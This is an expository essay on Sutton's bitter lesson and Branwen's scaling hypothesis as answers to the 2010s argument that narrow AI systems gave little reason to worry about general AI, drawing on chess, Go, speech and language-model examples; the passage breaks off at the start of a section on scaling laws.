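# The Bitter Lesson and the Scaling Hypothesis as Answers to Skepticism about Narrow AI

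## Narrow systems in the 2010s and why they were used to dismiss AI risk

The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis are claims about where progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from. The bitter lesson, which the computer scientist Rich Sutton stated in 2019, is that in the long run, general methods that use more computation beat methods that depend on knowledge people have built in by hand. The scaling hypothesis goes further and holds that a simple design, trained at ever larger scale on varied data, will become generally intelligent. Both answer an objection that many researchers raised to worries about AI risk in the 2010s, which was that every impressive system of that decade did only one thing. A program could beat a champion at Go but do nothing else, so a machine with general intelligence seemed to these researchers like something nobody knew how to build.

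### Networks, training and compute

Many of the decade's successes came from neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The input (the pixels of a photograph, say, written as numbers) goes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the total through a fixed curve *f*:

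y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The results from one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer. The weights *w* and the constants *b* are the network's parameters. Networks with the same layout but different parameters can compute entirely different things.

Training is the procedure that sets the parameters. They begin as random numbers. Engineers feed in an example whose right answer they know, and a formula, the loss *L*, measures how far off the network's answer is. A method with the name backpropagation then works out the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

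w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Then comes the next example, and so on, often for millions of examples. Nothing in the procedure refers to photographs, or French, or Go.

Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a plain network that uses each weight once per example takes roughly six FLOP per weight per example, two to produce the answer and about four to work out the corrections. A network with a million weights that goes ten times through a million examples therefore needs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, and a network ten times the size needs ten times as much. Training the later language model GPT-4 reportedly took about 25,000 specialised chips running for about 100 days, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), which would be nearly 7,000 years of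 work for a single chip.

Parameters are easier to picture when they are beads. In 1960 Donald Michie, a researcher at Edinburgh with little hope of getting time on a computer, built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Machine Learning Explained*, uses it to show non-specialists what machine learning is. Each box stands for one position on the board, and the coloured beads inside it stand for the possible moves. A human operator finds the right box, draws a bead at random and plays that move. If the machine loses, the operator throws away the beads it played. After a draw each bead goes back with one more of its colour, and after a win with three more. The number of beads of each colour in each box is a parameter, and there are 1,087 of them. (This is not a neural network, but it is an early case of reinforcement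 learning: learning by trial and error from a reward signal.)

Brooks simulated the machine and found that what it learned depended heavily on its opponent. After 4,000 games against a perfect opponent, it drew every game against that opponent but won 38% of its games against a weaker player, who moved at random a quarter of the time. When Brooks trained it against the weaker player instead, it won 56%. He also points out that nothing learned in one box carries over to another. If the beads in one box come to favour completing a diagonal, the beads in the other boxes don't change, because the machine has no representation of "three in a row". The nearest thing to such a representation came from Michie, who worked out beforehand which positions were rotations or reflections of each other and so cut the number of boxes from 2,201 to 304. Built-in structure is knowledge of this kind, which designers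 put in so that the system doesn't have to learn it.

### One model per task

An image classifier from about 2015 took a grid of pixel values as input and produced a score for each category on a fixed list, such as tabby cat or fire engine. Its last layer had one unit per category, and its designers trained it on a large collection of photographs that people had labelled by hand. Scoring those categories was all it could do. It could not indicate whether a fire engine was on its way to a fire, because no output unit represented that answer.

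A neural translation system from the same time had a different layout. Engineers trained it on English sentences paired with their French translations. One part of the network turned the English sentence into a list of numbers, and another part produced the French sentence from those numbers, word by word. Translating English into German typically required another training run on different sentence pairs and another set of parameters. The translator and the classifier took different inputs, gave different outputs and shared no parameters.

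Narrow systems were not completely separate from one another. Engineers often started a new vision task from the parameters of an existing image classifier, which saved data and training time. But they still had to retrain the network for the new task, and the result was another single-purpose system.

A system like this, which performs one task or a small family of tasks, is a narrow system. In 2016 a panel of seventeen experts convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) described the whole field as made up of such systems. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, said that each application took "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction".

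### The argument from narrowness

Few skeptics set their case out formally. At its strongest it has four steps:

1. Each success of AI covers one task, or a small family of closely related tasks.
2. Success at one task gives a system no ability at another.
3. Nobody knows a route from many narrow systems to a general one, that is, to a single trained system that performs many different tasks.
4. Worry about general AI is therefore premature.

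None of this requires that general AI be impossible. The argument also offers an explanation of why other people were alarmed. Brooks (2017), in *[FoR&AI] The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, gave that explanation in September of that year, as one of seven errors that he thought lay behind bad forecasts. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, had already made the same point. When a stranger gives us good directions, we assume that they can also tell us how to pay for the bus. That kind of guess usually works with people but fails with machines. Brooks (2017) gives the example of software that correctly labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who said the same could also tell you what shape a Frisbee is, whether you can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby can play, but the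 software could not. He wrote that the AI systems of the day were "incredibly narrow in what they can do", and that people who generalised from them as they would from a person got things badly wrong.

Brooks extended the point to AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He observed that a good human player adapts to a small change in the rules of a game, and that AlphaGo could not. This is good evidence for the first two steps, because it correctly describes what those systems did.

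Brooks thought general AI was possible in principle, and says he would never have gone into the field otherwise, but he wrote that "we have no real idea yet how to build one". To show how far off it was, he said that no program in 2017 could understand a one-page piece of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That gap closed sooner than his tone suggested. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the main findings of the 2026 edition of the Stanford study, which includes software development among the fields that people had believed to be beyond AI's reach and that AI is already transforming.

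The best-known slogan came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. He told the interviewer in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. An evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Siegel (2015) shared the interview on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February of that year. Ng kept using the comparison. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported. He also applied it to general AI at a symposium on the effects of machine learning, with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit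 that works on risks from advanced technology.

Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that "AI today is still very limited" and that almost all the value of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) came from supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with the right answers attached. The classifier and the translator above are both of this type. In March 2017 he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he saw "no clear path to how AI can become sentient". That is a claim about sentience, which is separate from the third step of the argument. A system could do many tasks, and a lot of damage, without being sentient or evil, and people who worried about general AI were mostly worried about what it could do. Ng's point about productive work is also separate from narrowness. Someone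 could agree that general AI was decades off and still think that preparing for it would take decades.

The 2016 Stanford panel had more authority than either man, though it was not independent of both, since Brooks was a member. It "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because no one had developed machines with long-term goals and intent of their own, or was likely to soon. A few pages later, the panel added that no approach it had considered suggested that a "general purpose" AI existed. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) called the frightening portrayals in films and novels "fictional". The panel's brief was the effect of AI on a typical North American city by 2030, in eight areas such as transport and healthcare, so general AI was not its main subject. Ten years later, according to Smith, its successor listed among its findings that "AI risks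 once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

### Narrow systems and general methods

The argument is weakest in moving from its second step to its third, which is where Sutton and the proponents of scaling attack it. The first two steps are about trained systems, but the third is about what researchers could go on to build, which depends on their methods. The skeptic therefore has to assume that a method that has so far produced only narrow systems is itself narrow.

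A general method is a procedure, such as search or learning, that people can apply to many problems with little change. A general system is a single trained system that performs many different tasks. The image classifier and the translator were both narrow systems, but researchers built them with the same general method, in which they chose a network, defined a loss, ran backpropagation and adjusted the weights. DeepMind's AlphaZero later made this difference clearer by using one learning procedure to master chess, shogi and Go in three separate training runs.

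Brooks argued that the methods were narrow as well as the systems. He wrote in the 2017 essay that machine learning needed special-purpose code to process the input, special sets of training data and "a custom learning structure for each new problem domain". Michie's handling of the rotations and reflections is a small example of this work. Ng similarly told his Stanford audience that a company could not download an open-source package and apply it to its problem, which was why talent was so scarce. Brooks and Ng had both built such systems, and there is no reason to doubt their account of how much work it took.

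But they were describing the situation in about 2017. The question for the future was whether the amount of custom work per problem was falling, and the Stanford panel's own survey gives some evidence that it was. AI100 describes data-driven learning displacing several specialised traditions: logic-based reasoning, planning, physics-based approaches to vision, and older control and mapping techniques in robotics. The panel wrote that deep learning's algorithms "can be applied widely" wherever a task depends on recognising patterns. So the methods were becoming more general while the systems stayed narrow. The panel did not expect this to last. It predicted that some traditional forms of AI would return as practitioners ran into the "inevitable limitations" of training networks end to end.

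If the methods are general, the third step can be true without supporting the fourth. Perhaps nobody knew how to combine a classifier, a translator and a Go program into a general system, but that was unnecessary if someone could use the same learning procedure to train one network on a task so broad that doing it well required many abilities. This gap in the skeptics' argument does not show that general AI was near. General methods might have kept producing narrow systems if no such task existed or if the compute it needed stayed out of reach.

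Brooks argued against counting on faster computers for further progress. He wrote that deep learning had taken thirty years to develop and that nobody had predicted it. He called it "an isolated event", with no law to predict when the next one would arrive. He also warned that exponential trends could stop without warning. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Had that trend continued, the 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone on sale when he wrote held 256.

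## Sutton's bitter lesson: search, learning and cheaper computation

Brooks regarded deep learning as an isolated event that no law could have predicted, but Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, fitted it into a pattern. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (13 March 2019), he reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods win in the end "by a large margin". He attributed this to Moore's law, or more exactly to the broader exponential fall in the cost of computation.

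If Sutton is right, the custom work that Brooks and Ng described in 2017 was a stage that AI problems pass through and poor evidence of how far the methods could go.

### Why researchers keep building knowledge in

A research project lasts a few years, and its team usually has much the same computers throughout. Adding what people know about the problem is then one of the few ways to get better results. Sutton thinks most AI research has assumed that the available computation stays about the same. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it then improve the most.

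Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' computing power grew by about 38% a year, and every tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% against them. Together these trends come to about 34 points a year. If a team spent three years teaching its program about pawn structure and gained 100 points, a rival that only bought faster machines would have gained about as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the rival's gain, because the later programs in the data also had better algorithms.

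Nothing stops the first team from buying faster machines as well. Sutton accepts that the two approaches need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice they do. People have limited time and become attached to one approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method so that it makes worse use of extra computation. He reduces the history to four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
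2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying for the researcher.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The lesson is bitter because the method that works best is rarely the one researchers favored. Since the world is endlessly complicated, Sutton advises researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and to build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

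Sutton makes a stronger claim than he needs to when he writes that using computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run". In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed. This milder claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to answer the skeptics' claim that the methods themselves were narrow.

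### How search uses computation

A search program works out what could happen next and picks the move with the best outcome. Suppose White has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The program plays out all four lines and scores the resulting positions, where higher scores are better for White. After A the scores are 3 and 5, and after B they are 1 and 9. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 1. White should play A, even though the highest-scoring position comes after B.

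If each side has *b* moves to choose from and the program looks *d* moves ahead, counting the moves of both sides, the number of lines is

N = bᵈ

Chess programmers call the number of moves available each turn the branching factor, *b*, and a single move by one side a ply. In Thompson and colleagues' example, *b* is ten, so four plies give 10,000 lines and six give 1,000,000. A machine a hundred times faster can therefore search two plies deeper without anyone learning anything new about chess. But each further ply takes ten times as much computation, so a steady gain in depth needs exponential growth in computation.

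Real games are much bigger. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives a branching factor of about 35 and a length of about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. These figures imply more than 10¹²³ lines in chess and more than 10³⁵⁹ in Go. No computer can search such a tree to the end, so a program stops after some number of plies and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without searching further. Human knowledge can enter through this function, since somebody has to decide what makes a position good unless the program learns it.

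In the small example, once the program finds that B allows a reply worth 1, it can drop B without scoring the other reply, because A already guarantees 3. Alpha-beta search applies this shortcut throughout the tree. At best, it examines only about the square root of the number of lines, which doubles the depth the program can search with the same amount of computation. People invented the shortcut, but it works for any game of this type, so it is part of the general method and not knowledge about chess.

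### How learning uses computation

More computation lets engineers train a larger network or use more examples. The supply of labelled photographs eventually runs out, but self-play removes that limit in games, because the program generates its own training data by playing against itself.

Computation done during training can also reduce the computation a program needs later. Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaGo, trained one of its networks to predict the winner from a Go position. They used 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself, because training on positions from complete human games had led the network to memorise the results. A single pass through the finished network was nearly as accurate as playing out simulated games with AlphaGo's strongest move-picking network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

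### Chess: Deep Blue

Sutton's first case is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. According to Sutton, Deep Blue's method was "massive, deep search", which dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

Deep Blue's search was massive. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that their machine had 480 special-purpose chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions. If it had searched every line equally, with 35 moves per turn, it would have reached less than seven plies. Campbell and colleagues report an average depth of 12.2 plies, with much deeper searches of the lines that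 looked most forcing.

But Deep Blue's designers also built in a great deal of chess knowledge. The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, most of them created and weighted by hand. For example, Deep Blue gave a rook a bonus for being on a column with no pawn in its way, and about half that bonus if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues write that the half bonus was critically important in the second game of the match. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games influenced the machine's choices in positions the book didn't cover.

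An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in February 1996. Afterwards the team decided that the search was good enough and spent "the vast majority" of its time on the evaluation function. It also more than doubled the number of chips, from 216 to 480. Since both changed, nobody can tell from the result which change led to the rematch win, and the team credits no single factor. Across the whole family of machines, between 1986 and 1997, search speed rose from 50,000 positions a second to at least 100 million, and the evaluation hardware went from one group of features to 38. This fits Sutton's claim that search was essential, but not his description of Deep Blue as a simpler approach that beat human knowledge.

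The longer record supports Sutton more. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs. But computers and programming ideas improved over the same decades, so a statistical fit will attribute to computing power some of the gains that came from ideas. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments by engineers, who can run the same calculation for longer and see whether the answer improves. They also cite a study according to which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer. Much of the progress since Deep Blue has therefore come from better algorithms. This is compatible with a lesson about general methods, because many of those algorithms are general, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only computation matters.

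### Go: from human games to self-play

Go took longer. Thompson and colleagues recall that in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. A computer did so nineteen years later. Sutton writes that researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, and that all of this effort proved "irrelevant, or worse" once someone applied search effectively at scale.

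Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, was an important step. The program plays many quick games from a position to the end, often with nearly random moves, and uses the average result to evaluate the position, so programmers don't have to specify what a good Go position looks like. As it plays more games, it concentrates on the moves that have done well so far, and its estimates improve. More computation therefore makes its evaluations more accurate as well as its search deeper.

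AlphaGo added learned networks to this. In each simulation it goes down the tree by choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the probability that a network trained on human games assigns to the move. A move that human experts would probably play gets a large bonus at first, which shrinks as the program tries it, so the search considers fewer moves. The network that predicts the winner makes the search shallower, because the program can score a position without searching to the end. AlphaGo gave that prediction and the result of one quick simulated game equal weight, and this mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

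Silver and colleagues also tested how much extra hardware helped. One version ran on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, and another ran on many machines with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. The larger version won 77% of the games between them, a clear gain from computation alone of about 210 Elo points for more than twenty times the hardware. Thompson and colleagues found a historical gain in Go of 246 points for each tenfold increase in computation, which would have given about 330. Part of the difference probably comes from the difficulty of spreading one search over many machines, and part from improvements in method that the historical trend includes. Computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation between Go programs.

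AlphaGo still depended on human play. Its first network learned from 30 million positions that human players had reached on a Go server, and correctly predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games (DeepMind, 2017). It started with random moves, learned only by playing itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al.) reports that AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after a couple of days and about five million games.

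AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for Sutton's claim that human knowledge can hold a system back. DeepMind removed the human input from its own program and got a much stronger one, which beat an earlier version 100–0. DeepMind also credits a new form of reinforcement learning, and the score does not show how much each change contributed, but human games were plainly not necessary.

### Speech and vision

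In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Sutton writes that many entrants used methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract, but that they lost to more statistical methods, based on hidden Markov models, which used much more computation.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of states that nobody observes directly, such as the phonemes a speaker intends. At each step the chain moves to a new state with some probability, and the state produces a sound with some probability. For a sequence of states *s* and sounds *x*, the probability of the whole is the product over all the time steps:

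P(x, s) = ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | sₜ)

Researchers estimate these probabilities from recordings, and the recogniser then searches for the states most likely to have produced the sounds it received. With 100 states and 50 time steps there are 100⁵⁰ possible sequences. But since each step depends only on the one before, the program can keep just the best route into each state, which takes 100 × 100 × 50 = 500,000 comparisons. The method therefore relies on both learning and search. Faster computers allow more states, and more recordings give better estimates. But researchers still chose what the states stood for and assumed that speech could be modelled as a chain. Deep learning later replaced much of this with larger networks and huge training sets, which Sutton counts as a further step in the same direction.

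In computer vision, early researchers looked for edges, or described objects as combinations of tube-like shapes called generalised cylinders. Later ones used SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches that change little when the image is rotated or resized. Sutton writes that the field has discarded all this, and that modern networks perform much better with only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

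Convolution is built-in structure, as Brooks objected in his rebuttal of the essay. A unit connected to every pixel of a grey image 200 pixels square needs 40,000 weights. A convolutional unit covers only a small window, say three pixels by three, so it needs nine, and the network uses the same nine at every position in the image. This reduces computation because the designers have assumed that an edge looks the same in the corner as it does in the middle. But the assumption is useful far beyond photographs. AlphaGo's networks treat the Go board as an image 19 points square and process it with convolutional layers. Researchers could therefore take most of a method from one field to another, which is the trend the Stanford panel had described in 2016.

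Sutton gives no error rates for speech or vision. Few people would dispute which methods won in either field, but his account cannot show how much of their success came from computation and how much from better ideas about how to use it.

### Weak and strong methods

The dispute is older than the essay. Researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods because they relied only on general principles, and methods that drew on human knowledge of a subject "strong". The names reflected which methods people expected to work. In the 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutton what had surprised him most in his career. Sutton replied that this dispute had been the biggest question of the old days, and that "the weak methods have just totally won". He added that he had always been rooting for them.

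By that standard, Deep Blue combined a weak method for search with a strong one for evaluation, while AlphaGo Zero's success came almost entirely from weak methods. Sutton was surprised by how well neural networks handle language, but he is unsure whether language models are an example of his lesson, because they absorb so much human knowledge from text.

### Nielsen's questions

Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider, wrote a set of notes that accept much of the essay but ask what anyone could do with it. He objects most to the word "ultimately", which could mean five years, twenty or a hundred, and so doesn't help a researcher choose a method for the next decade. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that a system built on AlphaZero's approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. His guess and Sutton's lesson could both be true. The lesson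 is difficult to refute because, whenever a hand-built system is ahead, a defender can reply that the long run has not arrived.

Nielsen also thinks that Sutton leaves out too much of what computers do. Nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator. In factoring large whole numbers, human insight into algorithms has led to far more progress than faster chips have. Nielsen suspects that people who answer that these are not AI problems are defining AI as whatever is hard to do with conventional programming, which would make the lesson partly true by definition. This is a fair criticism of the essay as a claim about computing in general. It weakens the argument against the skeptics less, because they were talking about abilities like vision and common sense, which nobody has managed to write down as rules.

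He quotes two scientists who suggest where the limit lies. The physicist Kyle Cranmer pointed out that some problems, such as lattice field theory (a way of calculating how particles behave on a grid), are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. That seems a better rule than Sutton's, because researchers can use it without waiting to see what wins in the long run. It also implies that computation will win in most of the areas that worry people about general AI.

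Nielsen's remaining doubt is about Moore's law. He expects it to decline gradually and the lesson to weaken with it, but he guesses that computation per dollar could still improve by a factor of a million or more over a few decades.

### What does not follow from the essay

Sutton's claim is about how methods fare over decades. He does not predict that one trained system will do many different tasks, and he gives no dates. All the winners in the two board games were narrow systems. Deep Blue is the extreme case because, although its search was a general method, engineers built it into chips with a move generator that was in effect a 64-square chessboard. A skeptic could accept the whole essay and still expect only better and better narrow systems.

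Patel raised this with Sutton, citing a remark by his friend Toby Ord about MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari video games. Ord had called it a general framework for training specialised systems, because each game needed its own training. Sutton answered that the idea was "totally general" and that the designers had not set out to make one agent for all the games. He may be right, but this is a claim about what someone could build, and none of his four historical cases is an example of such an agent. The scaling hypothesis tries to explain how a general method could produce one.

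Patel asked Sutton whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems could do AI research, since the supply of researchers would then grow as fast as the supply of computation, and hand-built solutions might become worthwhile again. Sutton replied that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years just because it had held for the last seventy. During that period, computation became cheaper much faster than human expertise did.

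## The scaling hypothesis: general ability from larger training runs

Sutton's lesson leaves open whether a general method will ever produce a system that excels at more than a narrow task. According to the scaling hypothesis, a single network will develop general ability once it is large enough and its training data is varied enough. Gwern Branwen argued for this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of a text, but the model could also translate and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its input.

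### The strong and weak versions

In Branwen's strong version of the hypothesis, researchers need one scalable architecture, meaning a network layout that keeps improving as it grows and suits many kinds of data. They then only need to train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour emerges "as the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". Branwen compares these larger networks to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

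The variety of tasks in a training run matters as much as its size. Researchers often measure large runs in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 of these, and GPT-3 took about 3,640. AlphaGo Zero used about half as much compute as GPT-3 but could only play Go, because its training rewarded nothing else. Branwen describes a milder case from video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at others, but those trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

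Branwen attributes the weak version to DeepMind. On this view, researchers have to find the right algorithms and in effect reproduce the mammalian brain module by module. Compute still matters, because the modules need a lot of it and each can scale. Once researchers had invented every module and built a system with the general ability of a rat, scaling it up would be enough to reach the human level.

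The argument from narrowness holds up differently under the two versions. If the weak version is right, skeptics in 2016 were correct that nobody knew how to build a general system, since most of the modules were missing. If the strong version is right, much of the method already existed, and the main thing missing was the willingness to pay for a large enough training run.

### OpenAI's bet and DeepMind's

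Branwen thinks that money and staff strongly influenced which version each laboratory adopted. DeepMind had Google's funding, many of the best researchers and a large store of private code, and believed rivals could not easily catch up. These resources let it work through the brain's abilities one at a time. It would spend heavily on an architecture that had already been shown to scale, such as AlphaZero, but would not risk the company on an unproven one.

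OpenAI had no such patron and far fewer people. If it had copied DeepMind's approach, it would always have been behind, so it lost little by betting on an idea that most of its rivals rejected. The bet needed a lot of money, and Branwen says this is why OpenAI, until then a pure nonprofit, set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment.

Branwen's account describes the two organisations from the outside, and it is too tidy in places. He quotes Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher whose group was surprised to find that networks with memory learned how to learn new tasks, whichever architecture the group used. "You can't stop it," Botvinick said. At OpenAI, Wojciech Zaremba recalled that before the company's project on the video game Dota 2, some colleagues had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end. Branwen also doubted that many organisations would change their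 philosophy because of GPT-3, but DeepMind changed quickly. By December 2021 it had trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021).

### Earlier statements inside the laboratories

People at OpenAI had held something like the strong version of the hypothesis for several years before GPT-3. Dario Amodei, who worked there and later co-founded Anthropic, argued in a 2017 memo about a "big blob of compute" that the amounts of compute and data matter a great deal, along with an objective that can use them, and that clever techniques matter much less. The memo was internal, so outsiders could not check it against results as they came in.

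OpenAI made part of the case publicly in "AI and Compute" (2018), a post that Amodei co-wrote. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold each year. At that rate, GPT-3, announced in May 2020, would have used more than 500 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, but it used only about twice as much. Branwen concluded that much larger models were already affordable.

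The Dota project strengthened the belief in scaling. Zaremba said that the big surprise was how well existing methods worked at the right scale, although he thought a fair amount of the work had been specific to the game. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said of the project that "we just kept waiting for the magic to run out". In the summer of 2019 his co-founder Ilya Sutskever put it more generally: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." These statements don't include predictions of which abilities would appear at a particular size. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do.

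### The argument from pretraining

Why should predicting text produce anything more than a good predictor of text? Pretraining means training a model to predict a large body of data before any training on specific tasks. At each point in the text the model gives a probability to every possible next character. If it gave probability *p* to the character that actually came next, its loss on that character is

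loss = −log₂ p bits

A model that thought the right character had an even chance loses 1 bit, and one that gave it a chance of 1 in 256 loses 8 bits. Branwen follows the average loss per character as training goes on:

1. An untrained model treats all 256 possible values of a byte as equally likely and loses 8 bits.
2. It learns that *e* is common, that *z* is rare and that a space comes every five characters or so. The loss falls to about 5 bits.
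3. It learns which words exist, then punctuation and plurals, and reaches 3 to 4 bits. The output is correctly spelled nonsense.
4. It learns which words occur together, so that "Washington" becomes likelier after "Jefferson". The loss drops below 3 bits.
5. It learns how words like "after" relate other words, and can produce "Jefferson was President after Washington". The loss is about 2 bits, and sentences have begun to mean something.
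6. It keeps pronouns consistent and imitates genres. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, its text sounds human for a few sentences.

According to Branwen, people reach about 0.7 bits on the same task. The figures are only illustrative and come from observing small networks that predicted text one character at a time.

The argument depends on the improvements a model can still make after the sixth stage. Branwen gives the example of a woman called Janelle who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that knows nothing about names and genders has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds 1 bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so perfect knowledge of pronouns would lower the average by only about 0.014 bits per character. Mistakes that come from forgetting that somebody died ten sentences ago are rarer still, and Branwen puts their effect below a ten-thousandth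 of a bit. These remaining improvements are tiny, but each requires something like an understanding of causality, common sense or a grasp of what other people are thinking.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Branwen points out that knowing facts often reduces a model's loss, while reasoning only rarely helps it predict the next word. A large model might therefore learn an enormous number of facts before reasoning is worth learning.

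A network will still learn the general skill only if that takes less space than memorising the answers. Branwen's example is addition. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general procedure would need, so at first memorising takes less space. But there are 8.1 billion ways to add one five-digit number to another. If the training text contains enough different sums, no network of reasonable size can store them all, and the procedure takes less space. This is why the strong version of the hypothesis needs large amounts of varied data as well as a large network.

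The argument applies directly to Brooks's Frisbee example. The photo-labelling software's training gave it no incentive to learn whether a Frisbee is edible, but a text predictor's training gives it a weak one, because somewhere in the training data the next word depends on the answer.

### Branwen's own doubts

Branwen says the pretraining argument did not convince him before GPT-3. He could find no flaw in its logic, but it felt "too much like a magic trick". Computer science has many methods that are universal in theory but useless in practice, such as AIXI, a mathematical design for a perfect agent that would need impossible amounts of computation. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but that doesn't show that any real training run would reach that loss.

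He lists several ways it could have failed. The signal from logical reasoning might be so faint in the noise that a model would need more text than exists. The models might be far too small. Abstraction might require a different architecture, in which case the current one would level off at poor performance no matter how much it was trained. Or training might work as intended but teach the model only surface details and ever more facts.

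GPT-3 persuaded him that the approach "would've worked fine" all along, perhaps even with older recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. The evidence doesn't go that far, because GPT-3 showed only that none of the obstacles had stopped progress up to its own size. Any of them could still do so at larger sizes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) also casts doubt on the claim about recurrent networks. It compared LSTMs, a leading type of recurrent network, with transformers, the architecture that GPT-3 uses. The LSTMs did as well as transformers on words near the start of a passage but worse on later words, where there was more earlier text to take into account.

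### The scaling laws

The pretraining argument doesn't indicate how fast the loss will fall. Scaling laws do, and researchers found them by measurement. An early version came from Baidu, where Ng had been chief scientist. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that error falls as a power law when the training set grows, so every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The paper also found that better model designs moved the line down without making it steeper.

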